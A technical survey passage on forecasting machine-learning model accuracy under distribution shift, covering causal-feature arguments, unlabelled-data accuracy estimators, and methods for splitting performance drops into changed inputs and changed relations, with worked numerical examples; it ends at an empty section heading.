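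Nastl and Hardt found that models using all the features were more accurate in both domains, in every task, and that accuracy fell at least as much for the causal models. The second finding matters more for forecasting, because if the causal models had been less accurate but steadier, their test scores would at least have been better forecasts. Training methods based on causal ideas did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. The findings held when the researchers allowed for mistakes in classifying the features.

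*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the causal features had changed their relation to the outcome, while some non-causal features were stable. On this view, the study did not test whether causal models generalize better when the theory's assumptions hold, because it included features without first checking their stability. This is a fair point about the theory, but a forecaster would have known only that the features were causes, which was not enough to predict which relations would last.

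*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), however, describes an example in which a model with causal constraints had a higher error on familiar data but a lower one when the correlations among the features changed, as in the X1/X2 example when v rises to 4. This shows that causal constraints can help with that kind of change, but Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks are better evidence of how often they help with the changes found in real data.

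The case for causal features is stronger when people respond to the model. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that sets premiums using a car's safety features and colour, both of which are correlated with claims. Customers who want a lower premium can install safety features, which reduces their risk, or choose another colour, which doesn't. If the model uses only direct causes of the outcome, customers can't change its prediction without changing one of those causes.

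Kühne and colleagues also show when the error of such a model is known in advance. Suppose the outcome is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise, and nobody can alter that function or the noise. Then the best predictor based on those causes has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the noise, however people change the causes. Without this additive structure, the error can still vary with the mix of inputs, and the forecaster would need to reweight for the new mix.

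However, restricting a model to causes can discard useful information. If v were certain to stay at 0.1, for example, adding X2 to X1 would reduce the error from 1 to 0.09. Kühne and colleagues recommend using a larger set of features called the stable blanket, which can include effects of the outcome that people cannot manipulate. They prove that when people pursue either of two common kinds of goal, predictors based on the stable blanket do at least as well as those based on direct causes.

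In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) defends the search for invariance on philosophical grounds. He argues that people should judge whether a statement is true by whether it holds across relevant changes of environment, not by its probability under one distribution. For example, a neural network that adds three-digit binary numbers without error may fail on four-digit ones, because nothing in its training required it to learn the general rule. He adds that a model of the true process can have a higher training error than one that uses misleading correlations, as the model using X1 does compared with the one using X2.

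His argument depends on which changes count as relevant. He quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that identifying a problem's essential features is equivalent to choosing the transformations that leave it essentially the same. A forecaster makes the same choice when deciding whether to allow for a worse instrument, a noisier outcome, or both.

### Testing the loss of a finished model

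The forecaster can avoid the question of which features are causes by looking for stability in the model's own loss. The procedure adapts the first two steps of invariant causal prediction:

1. Record the model's loss on labelled cases from several past environments.
2. Choose some attributes of the inputs and fit one model that predicts the loss from them, using all the environments together.
3. Check whether the actual losses are higher or lower than predicted in any environment.

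If the average loss at each value of the attributes differs between past environments by no more than chance would produce, the forecaster can provisionally treat it as stable and reweight it to the deployment mix. Unlike a developer training a new model, the forecaster does not need the prediction rule to be invariant. Nor does the forecaster need to find the features common to all the sets of attributes that pass this test. If several sets pass and give different forecasts, the forecaster should report the range.

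Suppose the developers in the easy/hard example have 1,000 graded cases from each of two past customers. Hard inputs make up 10% of the first customer's cases and 50% of the second's. The model's accuracy was 91.5% for the first customer and 77.5% for the second, so its overall loss was not stable. But if it got about 95% of easy inputs and 60% of hard ones right for both customers, the difference in their shares of hard inputs explains the gap. The forecast for a third customer with 40% hard inputs is then 81%.

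If the model had instead got only 45% of the second customer's hard inputs right, the difference of 15 points would be 2.8 standard errors, and the forecaster should reject the assumption that accuracy on hard inputs is stable. The forecast for the third customer would be 81% using the first customer's figure and 75% using the second's. Because the first customer supplied only 100 hard inputs, the check would often miss a difference of ten points, which would change overall accuracy at the third customer by four points.

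The same procedure distinguishes the two models in the earlier example. The X2 model's loss tripled between A and B, and X1 doesn't explain the increase, so a forecaster would know before release that the average past error of 0.2 was unreliable. The X1 model passes with an error of 1. A forecast of 1 is correct if the instrument gets worse but wrong if the noise in Y doubles, because that noise never changed in the past data.

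### Treating past environments as a sample

If no set of attributes explains the differences in loss, the forecaster can treat the past environments as a random sample and assume the next one will come from the same population. This doesn't require any relation to be invariant, but the model must be fixed before the comparison, because its loss would probably be lower in environments that supplied its training data.

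If the next environment is exchangeable with the m past ones, it has a 1/(m + 1) chance of having the highest loss, ignoring ties. This is 33% with two past environments, 10% with nine and 5% with 19. The range from the lowest past loss to the highest contains the next loss with probability (m − 1)/(m + 1), so a 95% interval requires 39 past environments. These probabilities do not depend on the number of cases in each environment.

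Quantile risk minimization uses the same assumption to train a model. It minimizes a chosen quantile of the loss across environments, such as the level the loss would stay below in 90% of them, instead of the average or the largest loss. A forecaster can estimate that quantile directly for a finished model.

Suppose a model's accuracy averages 85% over ten hospitals, with 1,000 graded cases from each, and the hospitals' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points. Treating all 10,000 cases as one sample would give a margin of error of 0.7 points. But if accuracy follows a bell curve across hospitals, the 95% range for accuracy at an eleventh hospital is about 9.5 points either way.

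| Past data | Range for one new hospital |
|---|---|
| 10 hospitals, 1,000 cases each | ± 9.5 points |
| 10 hospitals, 100,000 cases each | ± 9.5 points |
| 40 hospitals, 250 cases each | ± 8.2 points |
| Unlimited hospitals and cases | ± 7.8 points |

A hundred times as many cases from the same hospitals would barely narrow the range. Spreading the original 10,000 cases over 40 hospitals would narrow it a little, but it can't fall below 7.8 points because the hospitals themselves differ.

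*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) builds such differences into the model. Invariance methods assume that an environment affects the outcome only through the features. If hospitals use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia, the same chest X-ray can have different correct labels, and in general no choice of features will give an invariant relation. The paper's method gives each environment its own random adjustment, estimates from past data how much these adjustments vary, and averages over them to make predictions in a new environment. The paper reports that this method outperformed invariance methods in a range of difficult tests.

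Suppose a numerical outcome has ordinary noise with variance 1, and each environment also raises or lowers all outcomes by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even the best model would then have an average squared error of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 in new environments, and its error would be 2 in an environment that raises outcomes by 1. Slavutsky and Blei prove that, for the measure of loss they use, the part due to not knowing the new environment's effect is the same for every predictor, so better training can't remove it.

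The forecaster has to estimate how much environments vary, and the precision of that estimate also depends on the number of environments. With five environments, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation across environments runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even if each environment has unlimited cases.

These calculations can also fail if the environments are years. Suppose a model's error rate rose from 8% to 9%, 10% and 11% over four years. The chance of an error rate above 11% in the fifth year would be one in five if the years were a random sample, but it is close to certain if the trend continues.

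## Can unlabelled deployment inputs reveal a model's accuracy?

Unlabelled deployment inputs can give a useful estimate of a model's accuracy, but only if some link between the model's outputs and its errors is the same in deployment as in evaluation. The inputs alone can't confirm this link, because the same inputs can occur with different outcomes. Weighting uses deployment inputs to estimate the new mix of inputs. Other methods run the model on these inputs and estimate its accuracy from its confidence or its agreement with other models. Most of these methods date from 2020 to 2023 and were designed for image classifiers. A broad comparison from 2025 found that they work well on some kinds of shift and fail on others.

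### Confidence

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the answer it chooses. If the classifier were calibrated in deployment, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy, but neural networks are often overconfident.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, correct for this with a "difference of confidences". In its simplest form, the method assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does:

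forecast accuracy = evaluation accuracy − (average confidence in evaluation − average confidence in deployment)

The hidden stability assumption is that the model is overconfident by the same amount in P and Q. To see what happens when it isn't, suppose the model in the easy/hard example has an average confidence of 97% on easy inputs and 72% on hard ones. It is then overconfident by 2 points on the easy ones and 12 on the hard ones.

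Average confidence in evaluation: 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 72% = 94.5%

Average confidence in deployment: 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 72% = 87%

Forecast accuracy: 91.5% − (94.5% − 87%) = 84%

This estimate is closer to the true accuracy of 81% than the test score of 91.5% or the average confidence of 87%. It is still three points too high, because the model's overconfidence grew from 3 points to 6 as hard inputs became more common.

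A forecaster with labelled data from other shifts can estimate how many points accuracy tends to fall for each point that confidence falls (1.4 in this example). Guillory and colleagues fitted such a relation on artificially altered photographs, then tested it on six natural shifts with 12 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The average error was 23 points for the unadjusted test score, 9.2 for average confidence, 7.2 for the simple difference of confidences, and 5.0 for the fitted relation. On a set of photographs collected because they had fooled a classifier, even the fitted relation was wrong by 39 points.

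How well an estimator compared with others also depended on the kind of shift used to test it. On new artificial alterations, an estimate based on the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two sets of inputs are, had the same 3.9-point error as the fitted difference of confidences. On natural shifts, the Fréchet estimate did worse than plain average confidence.

### A threshold on confidence

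Garg and colleagues propose an alternative called average thresholded confidence:

1. On the evaluation data, find the threshold at which the share of inputs with lower confidence equals the model's error rate.
2. Use the share of deployment inputs below that threshold as the forecast error rate.

Suppose the model gets 85 of 1,000 evaluation cases wrong, and its confidence is below 0.62 on exactly 85 of the 1,000. If 1,900 of 10,000 deployment inputs have a confidence below 0.62, the forecast error rate is 19% and the forecast accuracy is 81%.

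The method requires only that wrong answers above the confidence threshold be as numerous in deployment as right answers below it, as they are by construction in evaluation. This balance can fail even if m(x) is stable. Suppose 3% of easy inputs and 58% of hard ones fall below the threshold. The estimated error rate is then 8.5% on the evaluation mix, which is correct, but 25% on the deployment mix, so the forecast accuracy is 75% when the true accuracy is 81%. The forecast can also be too high. If the model gets only 45% of users' hard inputs right but its confidence is the same as before, a forecast of 81% will not change, even though the true accuracy is 75%.

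Garg and colleagues prove that a classifier's confident errors and low-confidence right answers balance in a simple model of classification with one reliable feature and one misleading one. The method then estimates accuracy correctly however often the misleading feature points to the wrong answer in deployment. The classifier makes confident errors on inputs where the misleading feature outweighs the reliable one. If the reliable feature covers a narrow enough range in deployment, there are too few low-confidence right answers to balance these errors, and the method overestimates accuracy.

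In their experiments, they first recalibrated each model's confidence on evaluation data. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points:

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
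| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

The last two rows cover images of subtypes absent from training, such as an unfamiliar kind of animal within a familiar class. Thresholded confidence was still the best of the three methods, but its error of 11 to 18 points is too large for most release decisions.

### Accuracy on the line

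Another source of information is how other models performed after the same shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of models, scored them on both original and shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. For many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a line:

Φ⁻¹(deployment accuracy) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(evaluation accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into 2. The fit is better on this scale than on raw percentages, which can't go above 100%.

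One of the closest fits was for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2, a later attempt to reproduce it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a slope b of 0.768 and an intercept a of −0.287 for this pair. A model with 95% accuracy on the original data would then have about 84% on the reproduction, and one with 85% would have about 69%, so the gap between them would grow from 10 points to about 14.

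A simplified case shows why a line might appear. Suppose that there are two equally common classes and that a model's score follows a bell curve for each. The probit of the model's accuracy then equals the ratio of signal (how far each curve's centre is from the cut-off) to noise (the spread of the scores). If the shift cuts every model's signal to 70% of its old size and leaves the noise unchanged, every model's probit also falls to 70%, so the models lie on a line with a slope of 0.7. Miller and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. They also allow the data to move in a random direction, which makes little difference with many features because a classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction is unlikely to depend on it much.

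To use the line, a forecaster needs deployment outcomes for at least a few models. A company that has measured its earlier models' accuracy in deployment could fit a line to those results and use it to forecast the next model's accuracy. This assumes that the new model falls on the same line, which may not be true if the training data changes. In tests on wildlife photographs, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, but on satellite images both followed the same line.

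### Agreement between models

The rate at which two models disagree can be measured without labels, and sometimes it equals their error rate. Suppose two copies of a yes-or-no classifier, trained with different random seeds, each have a 10% error rate. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If they share half their errors, both are wrong on 5% of inputs and they disagree on 10%, which matches the error rate. But if they share 80% of their errors, they disagree on only 4%, and a forecaster who used disagreement as the estimate would predict a 4% error rate instead of 10%.

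Baek and colleagues use a weaker assumption. They found that when accuracies fall on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks do too, and that the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. This suggests a procedure:

1. Run several networks on the evaluation inputs and the deployment inputs, and calculate how often each pair agrees on each set.
2. Convert the agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a line.
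3. If the fit is close, apply the same line to the model's evaluation accuracy to forecast its deployment accuracy.

Baek and colleagues report that their estimation method, which uses this relation, had an average error of no more than two points on data sets where agreement fell on a line. But the agreement and accuracy lines sometimes differ. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226. For the model with 95% evaluation accuracy, it would give a forecast of about 88%, compared with 84% from the accuracy line. Of the six data sets that fit the lines closely, CIFAR-10.2 was the only one with a statistically significant difference in slopes.

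Step 3 includes a check that the confidence methods lack. On two shifts, one between hospitals that supplied tissue images and one between wildlife cameras, neither accuracy nor agreement closely followed a line. A forecaster could have seen the poor fit in agreement without any labels and distrusted the forecast.

The matching slopes have been observed but are not guaranteed. They appeared only for neural networks, not for other models such as random forests. Agreement also can't reveal a change in the correct answers, which can happen when the program that sorts local from world news is used in another city.

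### When the line breaks or turns downward

Miller and colleagues found that the line fit poorly when they added random noise of equal strength in every direction to the CIFAR-10 images. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images.

Two models with equal test accuracy can differ in accuracy once the same noise is added to their inputs. Suppose one model relies on a feature with a signal of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another relies on a feature with a signal of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Both have a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, and so an accuracy of 97.7%. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features lowers the first model's accuracy to 81.4% and the second's to 96.3%. If the added noise had instead doubled each feature's variance, both accuracies would have fallen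 to 92.1%.

Models that were 95% accurate on tissue images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% accurate on images from a new hospital.

The line can also slope downward, so that models with better test scores do worse in deployment. This happens in the earlier example with a cause X1 and an unreliable instrument reading X2. A model that puts weight k on X2 and 1 − k on X1 has a mean squared error of (1 − k)² + k²v, where v is the variance of the instrument's noise.

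| Weight on X2 | Average past error (v = 0.1 and 0.3) | Error when v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| 0.83 | 0.17 | 2.81 |

Each step down the table improves the past score and worsens performance after the shift.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the outcome, can be enough to produce a negative correlation between test accuracy and deployment accuracy. For example, if some training labels are wrong, a flexible model can fit them by relying on irrelevant details of the inputs. This causes few errors in the evaluation data if those details hardly vary there, but it can cause many in deployment if they vary more. If the models that fit their training data most closely also have the best test scores, the best-scoring models will be the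 worst affected. Misleading features can have a similar effect by keeping a model from learning the more complex features it should use. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the deployment error under stated conditions on the noise and the nuisance features.

So a line fitted to test scores and deployment performance under one shift is weak evidence about another shift. For example, finding that models with better test scores also perform better under ten kinds of image corruption gives a forecaster little information about performance at a new hospital.

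### Proxy models and a worst-case critic

A forecaster can also train a second model to stand in for the missing labels. In 2020, Chuang and colleagues proposed using domain-invariant models for this, meaning models trained so that their internal features are similar for evaluation and deployment inputs. The forecaster trains the second model on labelled evaluation data and unlabelled deployment inputs, then estimates the original model's error rate as the rate at which the two models disagree on the deployment inputs.

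The estimate can be wrong by at most the proxy's error rate in deployment. If the two models disagree on 15% of inputs and the proxy is wrong on 10%, the original model's error rate is between 5% and 25%. But the proxy's error rate is also unknown, and training for domain invariance can increase it. For instance, if a disease becomes more common, making the two populations' features look alike may cause the proxy to classify some sick patients as healthy.

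Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that the method of Chuang and colleagues also requires a lot of computation and tuning, and that its theoretical error bounds can't be computed in practice. Their own method looks for a pessimistic stand-in instead of an accurate one. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model as often as possible on evaluation inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on deployment inputs. The difference between the two disagreement rates is the disagreement discrepancy:

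deployment error ≤ evaluation error + (disagreement in deployment − disagreement in evaluation) + sampling margin

If the critic were the true labelling rule, the first two terms would add up to exactly the model's deployment error. The bound therefore assumes that the true rule increases the model's error no more than the critic would. The critic is a linear classifier on either the model's internal features or its logits (the scores it gives to the possible answers). Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the assumption is reasonable because nobody chose the true labels to make this model fail.

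If the critic disagrees with the model in the running example on 2% of evaluation inputs and 25% of deployment inputs, the bound on deployment error is 8.5% + (25% − 2%) = 31.5%, before the sampling margin. With 5,000 inputs of each kind and a 1% chance of failure, the margin is 4.8 points, so accuracy should be at least 63.7%.

This bound is tighter than the earlier one from Ben-David and colleagues because it considers only pairs of predictors that include the model itself. It also replaces the unmeasurable term λ with the assumption about the critic, but that assumption can also fail. In the odd-and-even example, a critic limited to a single cut-off could not separate such finely spaced points. It would find almost no discrepancy, so the bound would be close to zero even if the model were wrong on every deployment input.

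Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image benchmarks. The table leaves out models trained to be domain-invariant, and gives the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the estimate:

| Method | True error no higher than estimate | Average error of estimate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 17% | 10.6 |
| Thresholded confidence | 29% | 6.7 |
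| Critic using logits | 99% | 14.9 |
| Critic using internal features | 100% | 28.1 |
| Critic using logits, no sampling margin | 76% | 8.9 |

The first three methods were not designed to give upper bounds, but when they were wrong, they usually overestimated accuracy. Even thresholded confidence, the most accurate method in the table, did so about 71% of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that the overestimates tended to grow as true accuracy fell, so these methods were least reliable for the models most likely to cause problems.

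The critic's bound was much safer but loose. For a model with 81% true accuracy, a typical bound computed from the logits would guarantee only about 66%. For models trained to be domain-invariant, the logit bound held only 75% of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because such training deliberately makes it harder for a critic to treat evaluation and deployment inputs differently. A bound computed from internal features held for these models too, with an average gap of 19 points between the bound and true accuracy.

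### How the estimators compare across shifts

The studies that introduced these estimators tested them on different models and data sets, and often on artificial corruptions. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten estimators on the same 1,444 models and 29 data sets. It left out methods that require training additional models, so it doesn't cover proxies or critics.

Their main measure is the rank correlation between estimated and true performance across the models for each data set. A value of 1 means that the estimator put the models in the right order, and a negative value means that it tended to rank better models lower. The measure does not show whether the forecasts were accurate. If three models have accuracies of 81%, 75% and 70%, estimates of 96%, 90% and 85% would get a perfect score even though each is 15 points too high.

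Four estimators did relatively well overall. Three were thresholded confidence, agreement on the line, and neighbourhood invariance, which checks whether a model's answer stays the same when an input is slightly altered. The fourth was a version of confidence optimal transport, which compares the model's predicted probabilities in deployment with the frequencies of the true labels in evaluation. The table gives their rank correlations on some of the data sets, and how many of the ten estimators scored above 0.7:

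| Data set and shift | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | Optimal transport | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2, repeated collection | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 5 |
| DomainNet, new artistic styles | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 2 |
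| TerraInc, new wildlife cameras | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.36 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 | 2 |
| CelebA, worst group of faces | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert, worst group of patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimators did well on NICO++ because new backgrounds cause mostly covariate shift. But the results for wildlife cameras show that a large covariate shift isn't always easy to handle.

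The worst results came from data sets in which a misleading feature had been useful in training. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, most blond people in the training data are women. Models trained on it tend to confidently classify blond men as not blond. When the deployment data consists of blond men, a model that relies more on sex can be both more confident and less accurate. Yu and colleagues also tested five estimators on single categories from another image data set, where no misleading feature defined the groups, and the estimators' average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. This suggests that much of the failure came from the misleading feature, not just from the change in the mix of groups.

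Choosing an estimator therefore means guessing the kind of shift. The dispersion score, which measures how far apart a model's internal features place its predicted classes, had a correlation of 0.78 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where no other estimator scored above 0.7. On a set of online comments sorted by toxicity, its correlation was −0.85. Without deployment labels, a forecaster would have had to know in advance which result to expect.

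## How often does the relation stay stable in real data?

In the tabular data studied most closely, the relation between inputs and outcomes often changes from one place to another, which accounts for most of the large drops in accuracy. Evidence on drift over time is more limited, but it points more to changed inputs than to a changed relation. A study of repeated experiments found that the observed change in inputs often put a rough limit on the unobserved change in the relation, which is of some help to forecasters.

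### Splitting a drop in performance

With labelled data from both evaluation and deployment, an analyst can work out afterwards how much of a drop came from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method for this called DISDE. Write m_P(x) for the model's conditional loss in evaluation and m_Q(x) for its conditional loss in deployment. An analyst can compare the two only on inputs that occur in both distributions, so the method uses a shared input distribution:

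s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is high only where p(x) and q(x) are both high. The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

1. **From evaluation inputs to shared inputs.** The average of m_P under s, minus its average under p. This is large if deployment has more of the inputs that were already hard in evaluation.
2. **Changed relation.** The average of m_Q − m_P under s.
3. **From shared inputs to deployment inputs.** The average of m_Q under q, minus its average under s. This is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in evaluation.

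Take the version of the easy/hard example in which hard inputs rise from 10% to 40% and accuracy on them falls from 60% to 45%. The error rate rises by 16.5 points, from 8.5% to 25%. The shared distribution is 81.8% easy and 18.2% hard, which gives:

First change in the mix: 11.4% − 8.5% = 2.9 points

Changed relation: 14.1% − 11.4% = 2.7 points

Second change in the mix: 25% − 14.1% = 10.9 points

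The changed relation accounts for 17% of the drop. A simpler, two-term split first changes the whole mix at the old accuracies, which accounts for 10.5 points, and then changes the accuracies at the deployment mix, which accounts for the other 6. This split attributes 36% of the same drop to the changed relation. Both figures are valid because they average the same change over different inputs. The 6 points are more useful to a forecaster because they are exactly the error in the reweighted forecast of 81%.

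The shared distribution works better when overlap is poor. With equal numbers of evaluation and deployment inputs, classifier-based importance weights are h(x)/(1 − h(x)), where h(x) is the estimated probability that an input came from deployment. These weights become very large as h(x) approaches 1. The weights for the shared distribution are proportional to h(x) itself, so no single case can dominate in the same way. The drawback is that the second term measures the change in the relation mainly on inputs common to both distributions.

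### Checking the split on employment data

Cai and colleagues tested the method on cases where they knew the cause of the drop. In one, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicted whether people had a job. Its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states.

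| Term | Contribution, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| From evaluation inputs to shared inputs | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Changed relation | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| From shared inputs to deployment inputs | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The method correctly attributed about three-quarters of the drop to a change in the relation. A new model trained in West Virginia with education added to its inputs was 70% accurate in Maryland.

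In a second test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. The relation term was −0.01 points and the third term was 17.2 points, which correctly indicated that the problem was unfamiliar inputs. When they instead over-represented young people in the training data, the relation term was again close to zero, and retraining on reweighted data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

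The answer also depends on which features the analyst uses to describe an input. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classify land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. They used each network's own internal features as the inputs. For the network with ordinary training, accuracy fell by about 7 points. Changed features explained the whole drop, and a changed relation between features and labels contributed −0.04 points. The other network was trained to make its features look alike in both periods. This hid the change in inputs without making the forecast any safer, because accuracy fell by about as much and 5.3 points of the drop now came from a changed relation.

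### Small average drops can hide large ones

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-term split to subgroups. In its hypothetical example, a model that predicts hospital readmissions is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. A two-point difference may not matter clinically, but it could come from a 20-point drop for a tenth of the patients and no change for the rest.

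Their method, SHIFT, works in two stages. Before testing, the analyst chooses the smallest subgroup size to consider and the largest acceptable drop in performance. The first stage tests whether any subgroup of at least that size has a larger drop because the inputs changed, and separately whether any does because the relation changed. If either test finds such a subgroup, the second stage looks for a simple explanation, such as a change involving only one or two variables.

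The tests need less data than estimating the loss in every subgroup, because they only have to establish that an affected subgroup exists. The second stage provides weaker evidence, because it flags a variable as a possible explanation when the data fail to rule it out. With a small data set, many variables may be flagged. Singh and colleagues rely on a human expert to verify which one is the root cause.

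A forecaster cannot conclude that the relation was stable just because a past comparison showed a small overall difference. If the affected group made up half, rather than a tenth, of the patients at a third hospital, the two-point drop would become a ten-point drop.

### Large drops between places

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to five tabular data sets covering income, health insurance, moving house, taxi journeys and traffic accidents. Most of the comparisons were between American states or between cities. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of populations. In 87% of those pairs, the changed relation accounted for more than half of the drop. (The introduction to the study gives a figure of 80% for pairs in which the relation was the main cause.)

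The table shows eight of their comparisons. The last column shows how well accuracy on the line held across many models.

| Task and change | Drop in accuracy, in points | Share due to changed relation | Fit of line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
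| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the shift in the last row by resampling people from California. Changed inputs were the main cause only in that row and in the comparison across years, and these two also had the best fits. Forecasts from accuracy on the line were therefore least reliable in the comparisons where reweighting would also have failed.

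Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause is usually a missing feature, as with education in the employment example. When they added a census variable on how well people speak English, the drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, so someone with that variable could have made a fairly good forecast. They expect relations to be more stable for images and text, because the pixels or words usually contain most of the information needed to determine the label. The satellite result for the ordinary network fits this view, but one data set is weak support.

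The 87% comes from pairs that the researchers selected for a large drop, so it is not the chance that the relation will change in a new deployment. They also looked at five common benchmarks that compare the largest demographic group with the smallest, such as white men with non-white women. A model trained on the larger group did almost as well on the smaller group as the best model for the smaller group could, which suggests the relation was much the same in both.

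### Drift over time

A model is usually used on the same population that supplied its test data, but at a later date, so changes over time matter more to most forecasters than a move from New York to Bogotá. The health insurance comparison is encouraging because only about 0.8 of the 6.4 points lost over seven years came from a changed relation. The other 5.6 came from changed inputs, which a forecaster with the 2017 inputs could in principle have allowed for. The satellite images, taken at least three years apart, gave a similar result, and so did the census test of PAPE, where weighting removed most of the avoidable error over one or two years.

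That is still a small number of data sets, and none of these comparisons includes a sudden break such as a new law. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) reports that neural networks for tabular data often deteriorate when the data contain trends and periodic patterns. It traces part of the problem to how developers divide the data between training and validation. The finding concerns how to train a better model, and it doesn't separate the effect of changed inputs from that of a changed relation.

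### What 680 repeated experiments showed

The studies described so far examined drops that had already happened. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested whether the observed change in inputs can predict the size of the change in the relation. They analyzed 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, from two large projects in which different teams repeated the same experiments. They used the result at one site to forecast the result at another, then compared the forecast with the actual result.

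Researchers usually calculate an interval for such a forecast by assuming that the two populations are the same and allowing only for sampling error, or by assuming covariate shift. In the second case, they reweight the first site's participants to resemble the second's and allow for sampling error in the reweighted result. Jin and colleagues found that both kinds of interval contained the second site's result less often than they should have. Reweighting was not enough because people with the same recorded characteristics responded differently at different sites.

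They then standardized both shifts, dividing the covariate shift by the spread of the covariates and the conditional shift by the spread in outcomes that the covariates leave unexplained. On these scales, the conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift, but this pattern did not appear in the original units.

To see why, suppose an outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the covariates explain 10% of its variance, and both shifts have a standardized size of 0.05.

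Change due to covariates: 0.05 × √0.1 = 0.016

Change due to the relation: 0.05 × √0.9 = 0.047

The two shifts are equally strong, but the relation contributes three times as much to the difference between sites because the covariates predict the outcome so poorly. This helps explain a result that Jin and colleagues cite from a welfare-to-work programme, in which changed covariates accounted for less than 10% of the differences between sites. A finding that the relation accounts for most of a difference can mean that the relation changed a great deal, or only that the recorded covariates were poor predictors.

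Jin and colleagues used the pattern to build a third kind of interval. They reweighted the first site's results as before, then widened the interval according to the size of the observed covariate shift. These intervals contained the second site's result about as often as intended and were shorter than intervals that allow for the worst case.

The claim covers only natural differences between sites, with no adversary choosing the new population. The experiments measured treatment effects, and a model's accuracy may behave differently. Teams that repeat an experiment follow the same protocol, which removes many of the changes that a deployed model faces, such as a new data format or a different definition of the outcome. Also, nobody had tuned the treatment effects to the first site, whereas training fits a model to the patterns in its data, so changes in those patterns may hurt its accuracy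 more often than they help.

### Many small disturbances

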